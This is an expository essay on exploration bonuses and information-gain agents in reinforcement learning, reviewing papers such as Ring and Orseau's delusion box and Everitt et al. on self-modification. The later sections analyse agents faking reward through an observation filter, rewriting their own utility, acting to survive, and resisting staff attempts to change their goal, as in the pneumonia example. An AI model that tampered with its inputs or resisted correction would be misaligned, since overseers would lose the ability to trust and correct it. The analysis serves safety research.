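Suppose an agent's only act is to report a probability q(S) for each state S, and its utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. If the agent's belief is p, the expected utility of reporting q is Σ p(S) × log q(S). We can then derive the value of any evidence in three steps.

1. The agent does best by reporting its actual belief. Reporting p beats reporting q by Σ p(S) × log [p(S) / q(S)], which is a Kullback-Leibler divergence and so is never negative.
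2. The expected utility of reporting p is Σ p(S) × log p(S). This is minus the entropy of the agent's belief.
3. The value of evidence is the average of this quantity after the evidence minus its value before. That is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior, which is the information gain.

With logarithms to base 2, an agent at even odds between the two doors has an expected score of −1. After the 80% test it reports 80% and expects −0.722, so the test is worth 0.278, its information gain in bits. If the agent starts out 90% confident in one door, the test is still worth 0.105 to it, but nothing to an equally confident agent that has to open a door. An agent that opens a door has only two acts, and the same one may still be best after the test, whereas an agent that reports probabilities can adjust its report to any change in belief, however small.

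Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, used this result to justify designing experiments for information gain. Scientists often can't say what their results will be worth, and he showed that maximizing expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility. A more recent essay, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, sets out his conditions. An honest report must be the only best report, the score must depend only on the probability given to the true state, and it must vary smoothly with that probability. Any such score is a multiple of the logarithm, plus a term that the report can't affect. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits an earlier version of this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill and shows that the smoothness condition is unnecessary. (There must be at least three states, since with two the probability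 of one fixes the probability of the other.)

The second condition is the hardest to defend, by the essay's own account, and dropping it changes which evidence an agent prefers. Suppose the agent loses the square of the probability it gave to the wrong door. It still does best by reporting honestly, but at even odds the 80% test is worth 0.090 and the lopsided test 0.083. The logarithmic score reverses that order because the lopsided test provides more bits. Two agents that care only about accuracy can therefore prefer different tests.

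DeGroot points out in *Changes in Utility as Information* that each way of measuring information corresponds to some decision problem. If the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, the information in an observation is the squared change in the agent's estimate. If the task is to name the likeliest state, the information is how much more probable the new favorite is than the old one after the observation. For example, suppose an agent is 60% confident in the left door, and a test that names the right door makes it 73% confident in the right. The left door's probability falls to 27%, so the information in that result is 0.45. A result that names the left door contains no information by this measure, because the favorite stays the same. The expected information is therefore 0.20, and multiplying it by a prize of 100 gives the test's value, 20. DeGroot concludes that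 there is no sharp distinction between measures of information that depend on a utility function and those that depend only on beliefs.

The logarithmic score can also measure the growth of money. In Kelly (1956), *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, a gambler receives information about a chance event and bets on it at fair odds. Suppose the prize moves at random before each round, and a bet on the correct door doubles the stake. A gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth bets 80% of his capital on the door that the 80% test names and 20% on the other. His capital is multiplied by 1.6 when the test is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong. The average base-2 logarithm of these factors is 0.278 per round, which is again the information gain in bits and corresponds to growth of about 21% a round. Information gain therefore measures the test's value to this gambler. It does not measure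 the test's value to a gambler who wants the highest expected winnings, who would bet everything on the named door each round and have an 89% chance of losing it all within ten rounds.

These results also clarify what a designer does by adding an information bonus. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that multiplying the logarithmic score by a constant sets the reward an agent receives per unit of information. An agent with a bonus of η per nat therefore chooses as if, in addition to doing its task, it will be tested at the end on everything its model covers and rewarded with η times its logarithmic score.

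### An upper limit on the value

For an ordinary task, the information gain still limits how much evidence can be worth. Suppose the agent's utilities all lie within a range of size B, and the evidence provides I nats of information about the state that those utilities depend on. Then

value of information ≤ B × √(I/2).

The derivation uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates two ways of measuring the distance between beliefs.

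1. Let A* be the best act before the evidence and A_E the best act after result E. The value of the evidence is Σ P(E) × EU(A_E given E) − EU(A*).
2. Before the evidence, A* is at least as good as any A_E. Replacing EU(A*) with EU(A_E) can therefore only increase the total, so the value is at most Σ P(E) × [EU(A_E given E) − EU(A_E)].
3. Each bracket compares the same act under two beliefs. If D is the amount of probability that moves from some states to others, the act's expected utility changes by at most B × D. When confidence in a door goes from 50% to 80%, D is 0.3.
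4. Pinsker's inequality states that D is at most √(K/2), where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior in nats. This is the Bayesian surprise of result E.
5. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of their average, and the average Bayesian surprise is I. This gives the limit above.

The following table applies it to a prize of 100.

| Evidence | Information about the winning door (nats) | Upper limit | Actual value |
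|---|---|---|---|
| 51% test, even odds | 0.0002 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 80% test, even odds | 0.193 | 31.0 | 30 |
| Perfect test, even odds | 0.693 | 58.9 | 50 |
| 80% test, 90% confidence in one door | 0.073 | 19.1 | 0 |
| Sealed random ten-digit binary number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit is close to the actual value for the first two tests. It also implies a minimum amount of information needed for any given benefit. For instance, to gain half the prize, an agent needs at least 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) of information about where the prize is.

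The last two rows show that no limit holds in the other direction. The sealed number provides 10 bits, but none of them concern the doors. Putting all 10 bits into the formula by mistake would give a limit of 186, which is more than the prize.

Even when all the information is relevant, no single reward per nat matches its value. At even odds, the 51% test is worth about 5,000 per nat, the 80% test 156 and the perfect test 72. The first small piece of evidence is enough to break the tie between the doors, so it is worth a lot relative to its size. A designer who sets one value of η for a whole task will reward some information too much and some too little.

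### Information about the model and about values

A bonus can reward information about the value of actions instead of information about the world. Barron, Ben Amor and Obst (2018), in *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model*, compared the two amounts of information in a simple case where the model is linear, its uncertainty is Gaussian, and the value of an action is a linear function of what the model predicts. In every case they sampled, the agent's beliefs about the value changed by no more than its beliefs about the model, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, but they could not prove this in general.

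When the agent calculates values from its model by a fixed rule, the proof follows from a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. By this theorem, calculating one thing from another can discard differences between two beliefs but can't create any.

Barron and colleagues describe a bonus for information about values as a weaker incentive than one for information about the model. The weaker incentive isn't necessarily worse, because it leaves out information that doesn't affect the estimated values. But an agent that hasn't yet found any reward can't tell which details will matter. As a compromise, their method rewards information about a model that predicts only features a value-estimating network has found useful. In tests with three random seeds, this usually did slightly better than VIME, which rewards every change in the model. On one simulated walking task, both did slightly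 worse than an agent with no bonus.

### What a bonus costs in the bandit

In the two-armed bandit with one pull left, any bonus above 0.36 per bit (0.52 per nat) makes the agent give up reward for information it can't use.

The weight needed to cause this mistake rises as the agent learns. The table assumes that half of the earlier pulls succeeded, so the arm's expected payment is still 0.5.

| Earlier pulls of the unknown arm | Information from the last pull (nats) | Bonus per nat above which the agent wastes it |
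|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 20.5 |

The loss over an agent's whole life also has a limit. Compare the plan that earns the most task reward with the plan that earns the most task reward plus bonus. By definition, the second plan has at least as high a combined total, so any task reward it gives up must be no more than the extra bonus it collects:

task reward lost ≤ η × (information from the bonus plan − information from the best task plan).

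DeGroot proves that expected information adds up from one observation to the next, whichever measure one uses, though he attributes to Lindley the claim that this is true only of Shannon's measure. For Shannon's measure, the expected total can't be greater than the entropy of the agent's prior, because an agent can't expect to remove more uncertainty than it has. An agent that is unsure only about which of two doors holds the prize can therefore lose at most 0.69 × η in expected task reward, however long it runs. This assumes that the agent plans perfectly, conditions correctly on what it observes and does not discount future rewards.

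A bonus for prediction error has no such limit, since an agent can keep earning it forever by watching flips of a fair coin. The limit for information gain can also be very high if there is a lot to learn. In a building with a thousand sealed ten-digit binary numbers, the limit is 10,000 times the bonus per bit, even if none of the numbers is useful.

### Bonuses that fade

One way to reduce the cost is to make sure that the bonus disappears. Caron and colleagues prove that a bonus for information gain tends to zero as data accumulates, and that the value of any policy, counted with the bonus, approaches its value in task reward alone. Their proof requires that:

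- the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, plus bell-curve noise of constant size;
- the agent's prior gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one;
- statistical tests exist that can separate the true model from the alternatives, with error rates that fall exponentially as data grows.

The result holds in the limit of endless data, and the approach to that limit can be slow. For one common type of model, Caron and colleagues give the rate n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the true function is. With α = 2, halving this rate takes 8 times as much data for two inputs and 128 times as much for ten. These figures assume that the agent doesn't seek out the most informative observations, and in some problems it could learn faster if it did.

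When the bonus fades, the agent doesn't get back the reward it has already given up, and the fading doesn't help an agent with one pull left. Rescaling the bonus by its recent size, as VIME does, also counteracts the fading.

### Bonuses that cancel out

A different repair leaves the best plan unchanged from the start. The designer chooses a "potential", φ, which is any number calculated from what the agent has seen so far, and sets

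bonus = γ × φ(after the step) − φ(before the step),

where γ is the discount factor. Ambrogioni's early payments have this form, with the value of current information as the potential. The same cancellation works for any bounded potential in an endless task with a discount factor below one: the discounted bonuses add up to −φ(start) whatever the agent does, so the best plan stays the same.

Suppose the potential is minus the agent's entropy, the discount factor is 0.9, and 1 nat of useless information is available. An agent that learns it immediately gets a bonus of 1 and nothing afterwards. An agent that never learns it gets 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1 at every step, and the discounted sum of these bonuses is also 1, so the agent has no reason to give up any task reward for the information. Such a bonus can still speed up training because some feedback comes earlier.

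*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) proves that a bonus based on a potential over everything the agent has seen always preserves the Bayes-optimal policy. It also proves that any bonus without this form changes the Bayes-optimal policy in at least one problem. Earlier work had proved similar results for potentials that depend only on the physical state, such as the distance to a goal. Extending these results to beliefs is harder because the rewards an agent receives are also evidence.

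Lidayan and colleagues note that plain information gain equals a potential-based bonus with minus the entropy as the potential and no discounting. The bandit agent with one pull left still gives up reward for this bonus because its task ends. Nothing cancels the final potential, so the agent keeps whatever bonus it received for learning. The designer could restore the best plan by taking back 0.193 × η after the last pull, or by otherwise making the final potential the same for every plan.

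Taking the bonus back is less suitable when an agent trains over many episodes, because what it learns in one is still useful in the next. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, it must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, the policy with the highest total reward is arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task.

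They demonstrate this with 100 levers, of which one pays 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With a bonus based on this potential, their agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the one that pays. An agent with a bonus for varied recent actions kept switching between the paying lever and the others, because switching earned more, counting the bonus, than pulling the paying lever every time.

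Lidayan and colleagues include information gain among the bonuses that fit this guarantee, but whether it fits depends on how the designer measures it. A count of levers tried can never fall, but an agent's certainty can, as it did for the detective who was 90% sure that the coin was fair and then saw tails.

They also tested the stronger guarantee by training a network to play two-armed bandits with ten pulls, in which one arm paid 90% of the time and the other 10%. Their bonus depended on how many times the network pulled the first arm that had paid. When they used this number as a potential, the network learned faster and still reached the best strategy. It never reached that strategy when they gave the number directly as a reward, because if the worse arm paid first, the network earned more in total by continuing to pull it.

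Preserving the best plan does not guarantee that the agent will find it. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, a potential based on the car's current distance from the bottom neither helped nor hurt, while one based on the greatest distance reached so far sped up learning.

### Four tests of what an agent is after

Based on the calculations above, the table gives the most an agent should pay for different kinds of information, both when it wants information only for its use and when it also receives a bonus of 10 per bit. A negative number means that the agent would pay to avoid the information. In every case, the agent never learns the answer any other way. If it were going to learn the answer anyway, it would get the same total bonus whether or not it looked early, because the information gained at each step adds up to the same total.

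| Offer | For use only | With a bonus of 10 per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed ten-digit binary number | 0 | 100 |
| 80% test, after the choice of door is final | 0 | 2.8 |
| 80% test before the choice, prize of 100 | 30 | 32.8 |
| 80% test before the choice, prize of 1,000 | 300 | 302.8 |
| Ann's first coin flip, with a 20% chance of error | −0.13 | 0.68 |

**Irrelevant facts.** The experimenter sells information that has no bearing on any later choice, such as a number in an envelope. Varying the number of digits helps to distinguish a bonus for information gain from other causes, because an agent with the bonus pays ten times as much for ten digits as for one. An agent that pays the same regardless of the number of digits may just have a habit of opening envelopes. An agent may also pay because it wrongly expects the number to be useful, so it needs enough experience to learn that such numbers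 never are.

The experimenter offers the same relevant information before and after the last choice it could affect. Because the content is identical, a general liking for this kind of fact can't explain a difference in the agent's behavior. In the bandit, an agent that wants only task reward tries an untested arm when it has four pulls left, but not when it has three or fewer. The test works only if the agent knows how many choices remain.

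The experimenter changes the size of the prize but not the units in which the agent pays. With the 80% test at even odds, the most an agent should pay is 0.3 × prize + 0.278 × (bonus per bit). This amount rises in a straight line with the prize, and when the prize is zero, only the bonus term remains. An agent that wants information only for its use would then pay nothing. The formula assumes that utility is proportional to the prize, which may not hold for people offered large sums. In artificial agents, the training system may rescale rewards automatically and hide the change, so the experimenter should vary the prize within a single training run.

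An experimenter can offer an agent free information that will predictably leave the agent worse off. An agent with a large enough bonus for information gain accepts it, and an agent that wants information only for its use refuses. An agent may also accept because it failed to foresee the harm. To check this, the experimenter can offer the same loss without the information. If the agent refuses that offer but accepts the loss when information comes with it, it is accepting the loss to get the information.

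## Theoretical models of agents that seek only knowledge

An information bonus rewards an agent for learning as well as for doing its task. Some theorists have removed the task and asked how an agent would behave if it sought only knowledge. They give their agents unlimited computing power, so any strange behavior must come from the goal or the prior, not from poor planning.

### AIXI without its reward

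The theorists start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's 2000 model of a maximally intelligent reward-seeker, which no real computer could run. AIXI treats every computer program as a possible world that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations, including a reward. It initially gives an n-bit program a weight of 2^(−n), so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Each observation eliminates the programs that would have output something else. Like any Bayes-adaptive agent, AIXI considers how its beliefs will change as it plans, and it takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

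Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that AIXI depends on a teacher to define its tasks through rewards. His agent keeps AIXI's approach to belief and planning but has a different utility. The utility of a history h, which is everything the agent has done and seen, is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that fit h. The agent therefore prefers actions that leave as little weight as possible on the programs that still fit. Suppose eight deterministic worlds are equally likely, and pulling a red lever would narrow them down to four, while pulling a blue lever would narrow them down to two. The agent pulls the blue lever because that leaves a quarter of the weight instead of half.

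*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey with experiments, calls this the "Square" agent and also lists a "Shannon" agent, whose utility is −log ρ(h). The average of −log ρ(h) is the entropy of the history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) distinguishes such entropy-seeking agents from information-seeking ones.

### Why noise captivates one agent and not the other

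An improbable history is a sign of learning only if the world is deterministic. In a world with real randomness, an agent can make its history as improbable as it likes by repeatedly flipping a fair coin, even though it learns nothing from the flips.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined the Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent (KL-KSA) for stochastic worlds. The agent's utility is its Bayesian surprise about which world it is in, so it seeks information gain rather than improbable histories.

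Suppose an agent can flip the fair coin or open a cupboard that it is 90% sure is empty. The coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and the cupboard's contents have 0.47 bits, so the Shannon agent flips the coin and keeps flipping it at every later step. KL-KSA expects to gain 0 bits from the coin and 0.47 from the cupboard, so it opens the cupboard. The two agents agree whenever the world is deterministic, because information gain equals total uncertainty minus noise, and a deterministic world has no noise.

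*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small working versions of these agents, which consider a limited set of possible worlds and plan by simulation. In a demonstration titled "Hooked on noise", the Shannon and Square agents fixed on a source of random observations and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally. In another run on a 10×10 grid, KL-KSA had visited every reachable square well before step 200 and was still looking for more to learn. One square held a dispenser that paid out 75% of the time, and the agent was still uncertain which squares might hold one.

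More surprisingly, the Shannon and Square agents collected clearly more reward on a grid of this kind than a Bayesian agent trying to maximize reward. Aslanides had no good explanation. The dispenser's randomness may have contributed, since a square that dispenses reward 75% of the time provides 0.81 bits of entropy per visit and would attract an agent that seeks noise. If so, the agents collected the reward as a side effect.

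### Why an agent can't fake knowledge

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau argued that an agent can't fake knowledge by manipulating its surroundings, the way it can fake reward. For KL-KSA, this claim follows from two short arguments.

An agent's expected information gains add up over time to the entropy of its prior minus the average entropy remaining at the end. The remaining entropy can't be negative, so the total is at most the entropy of the prior.

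This limit on expected information gain is the same for every policy. An agent that initially considers eight possible worlds equally likely can expect to gain at most 3 bits of information over its whole life, whether it runs experiments, sits still or tampers with its own cameras.

The second argument concerns a single step. Suppose the agent can design a filter that changes each observation before the agent sees it. The agent knows what the filter does, so by the data-processing inequality the filtered observation can't provide more information about the world than the original. If the original names one of the eight worlds, it provides 3 bits. A filter that reports only whether the world's number is odd or even provides 1 bit, and a filter that always prints "world 5" provides none. A reward-seeker, by contrast, could set the filter to always print the highest possible reward, and would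 count each printed reward as real.

The total is limited only if the agent is a correct Bayesian with perfect memory and the unknown stays fixed. In practice, one or more of these conditions often fails. An agent that forgot which world it was in could earn the 3 bits again, and if someone moved the prize at random between two doors before every round, the agent could earn 1 bit per round forever. Even when the conditions hold, the limit applies to the expected total, and the actual total can be higher. For example, an agent that learns it is in a world it thought had a 1% chance of being real receives 6.6 bits, although its uncertainty about whether that world was real was only 0.08 bits.

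The limit can also be infinite. A bandit arm's payment rate is an exact real number, so an agent can keep refining its estimate indefinitely, though it gains less and less information from each pull. Some priors over infinitely many separate worlds also have infinite entropy. The argument about the filter still holds in these cases, because it compares one observation with an altered copy of it.

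### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, compares four idealized agents using an imagined filter of this kind, a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box, which can replace any observation with any other. Nothing else in the world can read this program. The agents have already explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists.

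The reward agent programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and r its average reward if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes the full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore the better choice when P is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

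The goal agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and this utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose the agent would need ten steps to achieve the goal in the world but only three to get the right observations from the box. The faked observations are then worth 2⁷ = 128 times as much as the real ones, so the agent uses the box as long as it gives the box more than a 1 in 128 chance of working.

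The prediction agent gets a utility of 1 each time it predicts its next observation correctly. It would make mistakes in a complicated world, so it has the box output something simple, such as an endless row of zeros. Ring and Orseau point out that the goal and prediction agents blind themselves when they use the box, whereas the reward agent can fake its reward and still see everything else.

The knowledge agent has the utility −ρ(h). A made-up sequence of observations can't rule out any world that contains a delusion box, since every such world would display the same sequence. To narrow down which of these worlds it is in, the agent has to observe its environment without the box altering what it sees. Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it may still try the box occasionally.

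They present most of this as "statements" supported by "arguments" and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Their statement about the knowledge agent covers a version that already knows which world is real, and they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly. They also assume that worlds are deterministic. If the box could pass on real coin flips, −ρ(h) would give the agent a reason to watch them forever. KL-KSA would have no such reason, so it supports their conclusion better than the agent they used.

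Aslanides' simulations include a similar choice for a reward-seeker. A Bayesian agent searched a grid for the dispenser until a special square came within its planning range of six steps. Stepping on this square would make every later observation maximally rewarding. The agent went straight to the square and did nothing useful afterwards.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far the agents could deceive themselves without losing anything. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the world, which can read and change it. They add a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code intact.

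| Agent | With the delusion box | When the world can also change its code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Fakes the maximum reward | Behaves like the survival agent |
| Goal | Fakes the signs of success | Depends on the goal; may look for safety first |
| Prediction | Fakes a predictable world | Much like the survival agent, but blind to danger |
| Knowledge | Does not use it consistently | Protects its code so that it can go on learning |

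The argument about the reward agent covers a simple case in which its code can change in only one way, by becoming the code of a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output zeros. The agent's reward from the box is 1 while its code is intact and 0 if it becomes the simpleton, which matches the survival agent's utility. The goal agent could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction agent has a harder choice, because watching for danger means seeing things it may fail to predict.

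The knowledge agent must stay intact to learn, but it must also keep interacting with the world, because it could survive without learning anything. Ring and Orseau describe it as "somewhat more timorous" under threat of death. The agent wants to survive because survival helps it learn, which is the reverse of the usual order, in which learning serves survival.

### Agents that can change themselves

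An agent may also be able to change its own code. Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) introduced the "Simpleton Gambit" to examine whether reward-seeking, goal-seeking, prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an offer of more reward than the agent could get any other way, on the condition that it turn itself into something that can only repeat a default action. An agent that maximizes utility accepts a genuine offer, since the offer is better by definition. If the agent is mistaken about the offer, it is left with very little and can't recover.

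The offer needed to persuade an agent to cripple itself depends on the agent's goal. No amount of reward would persuade a pure knowledge-seeker, because its utility doesn't include reward, but enough knowledge would. Suppose it has 20 bits left to learn and expects to discover 15 of them unaided. It should then cripple itself in exchange for a book that reveals 18. No book can reveal more than the 20 bits it has left to learn, so an agent that expects to discover nearly all of them by itself has little reason to accept.

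The gambit changes what the agent can do and leaves its goal alone. A more direct shortcut is to rewrite the goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

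- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then. It types the command, because every later moment will score 1.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts its future actions as if its code could not change. It sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and predicts how the change would alter its play. It foresees losing more games of chess and does not type the command.

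Everitt and colleagues prove that the realistic agent makes only changes to itself that are harmless by its original standard. For this to hold, the agent must anticipate the effects of those changes and judge them by its current goal. The proof assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what each change would do.

The condition matters for knowledge-seekers because they are only unable to fake knowledge if they keep the same measure of it. A hedonistic knowledge-seeker could replace information gain with a function that rates every moment as maximally informative. The realistic chess player would not rewrite its goal, but it might still use the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues say their result does not rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins. A knowledge-seeker needs protection against both problems, which a realistic KL-KSA would have.

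### Traps and the danger of thorough exploration

Orseau and colleagues also report that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. If the agent knows where a trap is, entering it would teach the agent nothing new and prevent it from learning what it still could elsewhere. They also prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, so it may not need to enter a trap to recognize one.

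Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about thorough explorers. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world, it eventually gets as much reward as any agent could from the same position. They assume that the real world offers no way of getting nearly maximal reward forever, and prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated". An incapacitated agent no longer has any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself, which they compare to a mental hospital taking away people's pens.

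The proof for the stronger form of asymptotic optimality has two steps.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action a number of times and then gives it up for good. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen but would pay the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent would fall short in that world, so to keep its guarantee it has to try everything again and again without end.
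2. If one of these courses of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, repeating it is eventually fatal. With a 1% chance each time, the probability of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%.

Cohen and colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so he was not asymptotically optimal.

The two results don't contradict each other. The theorem covers agents that guarantee near-optimal reward in every computable world, and KL-KSA doesn't guarantee this because it ignores reward. AIXI doesn't guarantee it either. Cohen and colleagues use a simplified Bayesian agent to show how AIXI can stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile because it raises the expected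 average reward from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failure at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 has fallen to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the safe 0.5 from then on. A knowledge-seeker would keep trying, because it ignores the missed reward and still has something to learn.

Even so, avoiding traps becomes weaker protection as a knowledge-seeker learns, because it has less left to learn and so less to lose. Suppose an agent can safely learn 6 bits of information. A lever has a 10% chance of being a trap that ends all further learning, and otherwise opens a room with 4 more bits. Pulling the lever also reveals whether it is a trap, which is worth 0.47 bits.

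| Plan | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Never pull the lever | 6 |
| Pull it first | 0.47 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.47 |
| Learn the 6 bits first, then pull it | 6 + 0.47 + 0.9 × 4 = 10.07 |

With enough time and no discounting, the agent leaves the lever until last and then pulls it. The agent avoids a trap if it is certain the trap is there, but only delays entering one it suspects.

This may also explain how agents that borrow KL-KSA's method of exploring can come to harm. Two such agents, BayesExp and Inq, pursue reward but sometimes switch to bursts of pure information-seeking. Near the end of a burst, the agent has little information left to gain in that burst, so a dangerous experiment seems to put little at risk. Both agents are asymptotically optimal in some sense, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that both end up destroyed or incapacitated.

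In a forum discussion, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen writes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or some other trusted entity. He and his colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that follows this approach. It maximizes reward but sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. Mentee uses information gain only to decide when to ask, so knowledge serves as a means to reward. Its safety depends on the mentor's.

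### Would a knowledge-seeker make a good general AI?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of their four agents that behaves as its designers intended. Their reasoning about self-deception is sound for KL-KSA, as long as the agent updates correctly and keeps its goal. But behaving as intended is a low standard if the designers asked only for knowledge.

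Suppose a pure knowledge-seeker treats patients with pneumonia. It is certain that penicillin saves 90% of them, and it knows nothing about the survival rate with a new drug. Giving penicillin would teach it nothing, while the first dose of the new drug would provide 0.279 bits of information, so it gives the new drug, and the patient's expected chance of survival is 50%. If half of the first 100 patients die, the next dose still provides 0.007 bits, more than penicillin would. With only these two options, the agent never chooses penicillin. It has no wish to harm anyone, but deaths do not lower its utility. If the staff tried to give it a better goal, a realistic agent would resist, because a version of itself with another goal would learn less. Everitt and colleagues warn of this resistance in such agents generally.

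The obvious repair is to add a reward for each patient who survives. This gives the agent a reason to prescribe penicillin, but it also brings back the reason to use the delusion box. The box can turn every reported death into a recovery and pass on all other observations unchanged, so the agent can fake the reward and keep learning. Even a cruder box that blocked out the world completely would eventually earn the agent more than honest work. Suppose the agent averages a reward of 0.5 per step for honest work, could fake a reward of 1, has 20 bits left to learn and gets a bonus of 1 per bit. Honest work can then bring at most 20 more in bonuses, while the box brings an extra 0.5 per step and makes up the difference within 40 steps.

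## Experiments in which exploration bonuses help or hurt the task

Researchers usually test an exploration bonus by training an agent with and without it, then comparing how much task reward each version earns. The results vary widely. In one maze game, agents trained on one task reward failed completely without the bonus but could succeed with it, while the same bonus lowered their success rate under another task reward.

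### An information bonus for simulated robots

Sukhija and colleagues tested MaxInfoRL on simulated machines that have to balance, swing up a pole, walk or run. They added a bonus for information gain to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that explores by keeping its actions partly random. Their method raises the bonus's weight when the agent's expected information gain is lower than that of a slightly older copy of itself, and lowers the weight when it is higher.

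They compared this agent with plain SAC and with four other agents built on SAC:

- two agents that pursued only a bonus for the first 25% of training and only task reward after that, one with a disagreement bonus and the other with a prediction-error bonus;
- an agent that added normalized information gain to the task reward at a fixed weight;
- an agent that used EIPO, a method that adjusts the weight so that the agent earns at least as much task reward as one that ignores the bonus.

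Sukhija and colleagues trained each agent five times per task and plotted the average learning curves. They report that MaxInfoRL consistently did best, while the other agents matched it on some tasks and failed on others.

The most informative test penalized the agent for large movements. An agent that explores by moving at random then tends to learn not to move at all, because it incurs penalties long before it finds the reward. Plain SAC did poorly, especially at balancing a pole on a cart and at walking. So did the fixed-weight agent and the EIPO agent, whose weight on the bonus quickly fell to zero. The two agents with a separate exploration phase did better, but Sukhija and colleagues had tuned the length of that phase by hand. MaxInfoRL did best, without such tuning.

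On a simulated humanoid robot, MaxInfoRL beat SAC overall but took slightly longer to learn to stand. Standing still requires hardly any exploration, so the agent had little to gain from the bonus.

The improvement may not depend on measuring information accurately. When Sukhija and colleagues replaced information gain with a bonus based on random network distillation, the agent did somewhat worse but still clearly beat SAC. Their information-gain bonus is also only a rough measure, because it assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in every task. With that assumption, a hundredfold drop in the variance of the networks' predictions, from 0.01 to 0.0001, only halves the bonus for one predicted quantity, from 9.2 to 4.6.

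The comparison counts steps in the environment, not computing time. In one implementation, 100,000 steps took 39 minutes with MaxInfoRL and 17 with SAC. In a faster implementation, they took 7.3 minutes with MaxInfoRL and 5.6 with SAC.

The earlier systems VIME (2016) and random network distillation (2018) both added their bonus at a fixed weight, and the fixed-weight agent in these tests follows random network distillation. Other early work trained agents on curiosity alone and introduced the task afterwards, which is also how the agents with a separate exploration phase were trained. MaxInfoRL replaces both approaches with a weight that changes throughout training.

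### Novelty without a task

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, build tools, stay alive and unlock achievements. The 24 adults and 26 children played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal and no visible score.

The researchers also trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each, for a million steps. One received a bonus for moving from familiar to unfamiliar situations (NovelD), and another received a bonus for reaching varied states. The third received a task reward of 1 the first time it unlocked each achievement in an episode, and it gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell. Adults beat both bonus agents on all five measures of exploration. The task-reward agent beat the bonus agents on most measures and roughly matched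 adults on the average number of achievements per episode.

No agent received both kinds of reward, so this comparison does not test the effect of adding a bonus to a task. It also favors the task-reward agent, since most of the measures count the achievements that agent was trained to unlock. But Lidayan and colleagues also measured how much each agent learned, and the NovelD agent had a higher information gain than the task-reward agent, even though it achieved less.

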